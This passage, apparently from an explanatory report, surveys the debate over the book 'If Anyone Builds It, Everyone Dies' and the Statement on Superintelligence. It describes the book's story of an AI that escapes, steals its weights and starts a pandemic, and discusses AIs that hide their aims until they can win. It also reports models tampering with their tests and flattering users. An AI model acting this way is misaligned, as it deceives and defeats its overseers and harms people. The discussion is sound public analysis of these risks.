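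Yudkowsky also played down an idea from his writing on Overcoming Bias, that human values are fragile. He had worried about near misses, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and fun but not about music or freedom. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, quotes him in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) as saying that current methods are too crude to get that close to human values. Yudkowsky now expects an AI to get some goals roughly right in training, then pursue them to an unintended extreme in new conditions.

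### Whether the wrong forecasts matter

Clara Collier, who is herself worried about superintelligence, compared the old argument with the new in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She pointed out that the young Yudkowsky had expected programmers to write AI by hand and had doubted neural networks for years. He had also predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, whereas chatbots have spent years there. He has admitted that he was wrong about neural networks, but he reached the same conclusion about the new systems as about the old ones.

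Collier thinks that if the danger doesn't depend on how people build AI, a chapter on how they build it today is not evidence for it, and that if it does, his conclusion should have changed when the technology did. She adds that today's models learn from human writing, so their values may be less alien than he expects, and that their misbehaviour has mostly had understandable causes. For example, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps users coming back.

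Harms agreed that the danger doesn't depend on the design. He said the book had a chapter on training because readers know ChatGPT, and because training shows how little developers understand about what they make. He denied that anyone had solved alignment even for current models, which have encouraged users' delusions and quietly disabled the tests their code was supposed to pass.

Collier and Harms also disagree about what the old argument was. Collier says that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected an AI's values to change suddenly as it improved itself. Harms says that this was never the core of the problem. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter supports Harms. It describes a machine that covers the galaxy with smiling faces because it learned the wrong thing to begin with, not because its values changed. This is close to what the 2025 book predicts for trained systems.

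So part of the argument still applies despite the change of technology. A programmed machine and a trained one would both have reasons to seek power if they had goals that power would serve. But the technology does affect how likely developers are to give a machine safe goals, and the evidence on that is mixed. Language models pick up from human writing much of what people mean and value, which nobody in 2006 knew how to put into code. But nobody can inspect what a model has learned the way they could inspect a program. It would be a strange coincidence if two such different methods both made disaster nearly certain, unless they shared some deeper difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares think the two methods do share one, because humanity will get only one real try.

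### One try or many

Kraus describes three comparisons the book uses to explain why a single try would probably fail. Faults in a space probe may show up only after launch, a nuclear reaction can run away faster than people can respond, and computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker. An unaligned superintelligence would combine all three problems.

Collier objected that slow or continuous progress would allow more than one try, because developers could learn from the failures of weaker systems. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered a similar objection in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the example of a general who gets one new soldier a day. His army grows smoothly but eventually becomes big enough for a coup, and tests done while it was too small are a poor guide to what he will do then.

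The comparison is good, but an impatient general might act too early and give himself away, and the government can hire guards every day too. Gradual progress helps a great deal if AIs misbehave while they are still weak or if people can read their thoughts, but much less if an AI behaves well until it can win. Some failures do appear early, such as models tampering with tests, but those of an AI that schemed patiently would not.

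Collier argued in a comment on Harms's post that whether an AI can take over depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI, so no particular level of intelligence is enough by itself. She expected a wide range of intelligence levels at which AIs outdo human experts but still can't overthrow humanity. She conceded that she had been wrong to present the classic intelligence explosion as essential to the book, but still thought its authors needed some sharp jump to justify their certainty.

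The book's takeover story illustrates the disagreement. Engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours, and it works out how to escape. It steals its own weights, starts a pandemic, and becomes a true superintelligence only after people have lost control. Bensinger said the sixteen-hour run was based on a real test of OpenAI's o3 model, so it shouldn't count as an unusual jump. Collier replied that a story in which the developers' safeguards fail does not prove that safeguards must fail.

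Sable can also solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026, and no AI has taken over the world. This suggests that AI can become brilliant at mathematics without gaining the ability to seize power, as Collier expected, though it doesn't refute the story, which was only an illustration.

Kraus thought the story was unrealistic for a different reason. In it, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects that an AI started the plague. Kraus expected the public to be more alarmed by the time such a system existed. He was right that alarm would grow, but by late 2026 the main international promises on AI safety still included no common limit on risk.

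### Sales and endorsements

The book reached number 7 among print and electronic nonfiction and number 8 among hardcovers on the New York Times bestseller lists, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These rankings measure the attention the book received, but not how many copies it sold or whether readers agreed with it.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Max Tegmark, who called it the most important book of the decade, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security. It also quotes Bruce Schneier, who in 2023 had regretted signing the statement on extinction. He now praised "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI". The actor Stephen Fry, quoted on the British publisher Penguin's page for the book, said it explained the subject better than any of the scores of books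 he had read.

### The reviews

Critics disagreed about the book. Tom Whipple, the science editor of *The Times* of London, found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. In *The Guardian*, David Shariatmadari called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and urged anyone who cares about the future to read it. Stephen Marche of *The New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, thought the authors were sincere but wrong, and said they had made no scientific case.

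In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the job-automation company Mechanize, also complained that a book with such a title should be full of evidence and was not. They were defending their business against critics who said its work would destroy the world, but the complaint has some force. Nobody can test in advance what the first superintelligence will do, but researchers can test some steps in the argument, such as whether training for success gives models drives that nobody wanted. A stronger book would have relied more on such tests.

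The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reviewed the book for *The Times Literary Supplement*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the book, summarised the review in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus agreed that superintelligence might come fairly soon, that nobody knew how to align it and that governments should worry more. But he saw no sign of malice in existing AIs and expected people to fight back. He also thought the takeover story required so many unlikely events that it was very improbable.

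Mowshowitz answered, as Yudkowsky had argued for years, that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. He added that Sable prepares alternatives in case a step fails. In a hypothetical case, a plan with five steps, each with an even chance of working, would succeed about 3% of the time, but an AI that could make 20 independent attempts would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. Marcus's objection is therefore weaker than it looks, but it still has some force because real attempts would not be independent and the first failure might alert everyone.

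The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, criticised the comparison with evolution. The main difference, Kraus explains, is that no engineer could stop evolution partway, test the results and make changes. Bensinger accepted that engineers have better tools. He said the comparison was meant to show only that a mind's goals can differ greatly from what it was selected for, and that developers would find many superficial fixes that failed under pressure.

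MacAskill also suggested that an AI with imperfect goals might be safe if it disliked risk, because it could prefer a deal with people to an attempt at takeover. Bensinger replied that this works only while takeover is the riskier option. Once an AI could win easily, leaving people in charge might be riskier, since they could replace it or build a rival.

MacAskill hoped to use each generation of AI to help align the next. Bensinger expected these AIs to get stuck, work against their users, or give wrong answers confidently. MacAskill replied that their help might well not be enough, but questioned how anyone could be so sure. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. He thought the right response was to try many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

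The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is justified only if that outcome is nearly certain. The book's comparisons, story, and claim that current methods are nowhere near good enough make a serious case for danger, but not for certainty. Collier wrote that she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, reacted similarly. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he called the first two parts the best explanation of the basic risk for general readers, but the thesis did not persuade him.

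### How the objections had changed

Between 2009 and 2016, the best-known objections, such as Ng's remark about Mars, were often about timing. In 2025, Ian Leslie of *The Observer* doubted both that superintelligence was imminent and that it would kill everyone if it came. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called the argument "fatally flawed" and wanted people to work on problems such as climate change instead. Marcus, long a sceptic about current AI, no longer argued for calm on the grounds that superintelligence was far off.

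Some critics, mostly in newspapers and magazines, still objected to the people making the argument. Besides Marche's comparison with Scientology, Grace Byron wrote in *The Washington Post* that the book seemed to be the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". By contrast, Kelsey Piper wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that the only question that mattered was whether the claim was correct.

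The objections to the argument itself were more numerous and more detailed than in 2009, when the AAAI panel reassured the public without publishing its reasons. This is partly because a book reviewer has to discuss the book, while a panel could ignore the mailing lists. But the critics also started from a different position than the panel, since Collier, Marcus, MacAskill and Shlegeris all thought the danger was real enough to act on.

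Some of them objected that an extreme message harms a good cause, an argument that hardly existed in 2009. MacAskill described talking to someone who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. That person took the risk seriously but refused to give because they had confused AI safety with a demand to stop AI. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* was a big factor. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten describes MIRI's opposite bet, that the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a blunt one.

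### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. The signers also included Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction.

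The statement was closer to the book's position than either 2023 letter, because it called for a ban on superintelligence and set no date for lifting it. But signers did not have to believe that everyone would otherwise die. Someone who put the risk at 5% could reasonably want proof of safety first. The statement did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would enforce the ban.

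### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that warnings of extinction do not mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They singled out the book's title as a message that people might notice and then reject. They reasoned that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that affect their own lives, but acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that these tendencies shape reactions to AI.

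Their main new evidence was an online test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk ranked last.

This method ranks messages against one another, so some theme has to come last even if all six would work. If the best message would lead 12% of people to sign a petition and the worst 10%, the two could still end up at opposite ends of the ranking. The test did not measure whether anyone signed anything, and three messages are a small sample of what could be written about extinction. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

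Some other details in the paper fit its conclusion poorly. The abstract says existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic danger that few Americans have experienced, did better than inequality or mental health. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57% in their own five-country survey who were concerned about jobs.

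Two of the four researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public pressure for AI regulation. Another worked for the campaign agency Blue State, and the fourth for a think tank. They had a professional interest in finding that careful messaging works better than blunt warnings. But they share the fear of extinction and say that warnings of it had moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find such warnings ineffective.

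Later evidence counts against part of their case. They saw no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk, but Americans' awareness of it has risen sharply since 2024. The headlines about catastrophe in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried readers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people shut such messages out. Some people have also acted, including the AI company employees who signed the open letter of July 2026. These employees are not typical of the public, but they have more influence over AI than most voters do.

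The evidence on voters fits the paper better. In Jain's poll, most of the voters who thought extinction likely still left AI out of their top two issues, and candidates in the midterms campaigned on everyday harms. Warnings of extinction thus seem to have changed many people's beliefs but not their votes, though nobody has yet run an experiment comparing what people do after hearing each kind of message.

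Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They accept that this anger might instead lead only to parental controls and age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing to stop a superintelligence.
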